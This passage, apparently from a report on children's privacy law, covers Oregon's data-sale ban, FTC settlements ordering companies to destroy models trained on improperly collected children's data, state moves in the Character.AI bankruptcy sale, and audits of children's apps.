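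The department describes the 2026 ban as covering children whom a company knows "or should have known" are under 16. Like the Sling summary, this description is broader than the statute's wording, and a court would apply the statute. The description probably still matters to companies, because only the department can sue.

Families rarely see a company sell a child's data, so complaints are a poor way to discover these sales. Oregon's act does give families a useful right to ask for a list of the specific third parties that received their data. The girl's father could use it to find out whether the homework company had given her answers to an AI developer, but the list would not show whether the company had trained its own model on them. Nineteen complaints were about this right, and the department found that many of the companies complained about did not comply with it properly.

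### Orders to destroy models

A company that trains a model on data it had no right to use may be willing to pay a fine to keep the model, and deleting the data leaves the model in place. The FTC addresses this by ordering the company to destroy the model as well.

The FTC did this in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. It first did so in a children's privacy case in March 2022, against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were at least 13, and that hundreds of users who did so later changed their profiles to show they were under 13 but kept their access. It also alleged that the companies kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent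 asked them to delete it.

WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data they had collected from under-13s without proper parental consent. They also had to destroy any models or algorithms they had developed with it, even if that data was only part of what they used. Read literally, the same wording would require the homework company to destroy its whole exercise-picking model if it had trained it on 100,000 pupils and lacked valid consent for 500 of them.

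In 2023 the FTC extended this remedy to education in a case against Edmodo, an online classroom platform that it accused of collecting children's data without valid consent and using it for advertising. The settlement ordered Edmodo to delete models built on data it had collected from children without authorization from a parent or school. It also included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay. Later that year the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition models along with customers' images. The Alexa settlement was milder, because it restricted Amazon's future use of certain recordings for training.

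These orders all came from settlements, so they show what companies will accept to end a case, not what a judge would impose in a contested one. The models were also fairly specialized. The FTC does not appear to have ordered anyone to destroy a large general-purpose language model. A few thousand children's messages might be a tiny fraction of such a model's training data, and retraining it could cost many millions of dollars. A company facing such an order would surely argue that it was disproportionate. The FTC could reply that the company should have checked for consent before it spent money on training.

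California and Oregon could try to obtain similar orders, since both states' privacy laws allow the Attorney General to ask a court for more than a fine. Neither state seems to have tried this under those laws. But both belong to the coalition that asked the court in the Character.AI bankruptcy to keep certain models out of the sale.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition has since won the auction for the platform, including its AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The sale still has to get through a court hearing in December. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) relays a statement from North Carolina's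 attorney general that the court has ordered a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert, to review any sale of user data and advise on its effects on privacy. This is probably the best moment for the states to intervene, because attaching conditions to the sale would be much easier than recovering chats and models from a buyer.

### What audits of apps have found

Regulators have brought only a handful of cases, but researchers who test apps in bulk have found that possible violations are common. In 2018 Reyes and colleagues published an automated study of 5,855 popular free Android apps for children. They found that most were potentially violating COPPA, mainly because of the software kits the apps contained. Many kits had settings that would have limited tracking, but most developers either did not use them or used them incorrectly, which is the kind of mistake Tilting Point made.

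*DiffAudit* (2024), by Figueira and colleagues, came closer to testing the rules for teenagers. The researchers used accounts registered to a child, an adolescent and an adult on popular services with users of all ages, including Duolingo, Roblox and TikTok. They recorded more than 440,000 outgoing requests, from before and after the user gave an age and consented, and sorted the data sent into types based on the definitions in COPPA and the CCPA.

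Services that followed the law's age limits closely should have sent advertising companies noticeably less data from the child's and the adolescent's accounts than from the adult's. The researchers found that some services differed little in how they treated the age groups. They also found services processing data before learning the user's age or getting any consent, and sending data that could be linked to a user to third parties, including advertising and tracking companies.

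The study predates Oregon's ban and the FTC's 2025 amendments, and the services may have changed since. It also can't establish that any particular transfer was illegal. Whether a transfer was a sale depends on whether the company receiving the data was acting as a processor under a proper contract and whether it gave the app anything in return. A recording of network traffic can show that a teenager's device identifier went to an analytics company, but it can't show either of those facts.

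The same method is even less useful for AI training. Finding out whether a company trained a model on children's data would require its internal records, a legal demand from a regulator, or an employee willing to talk.
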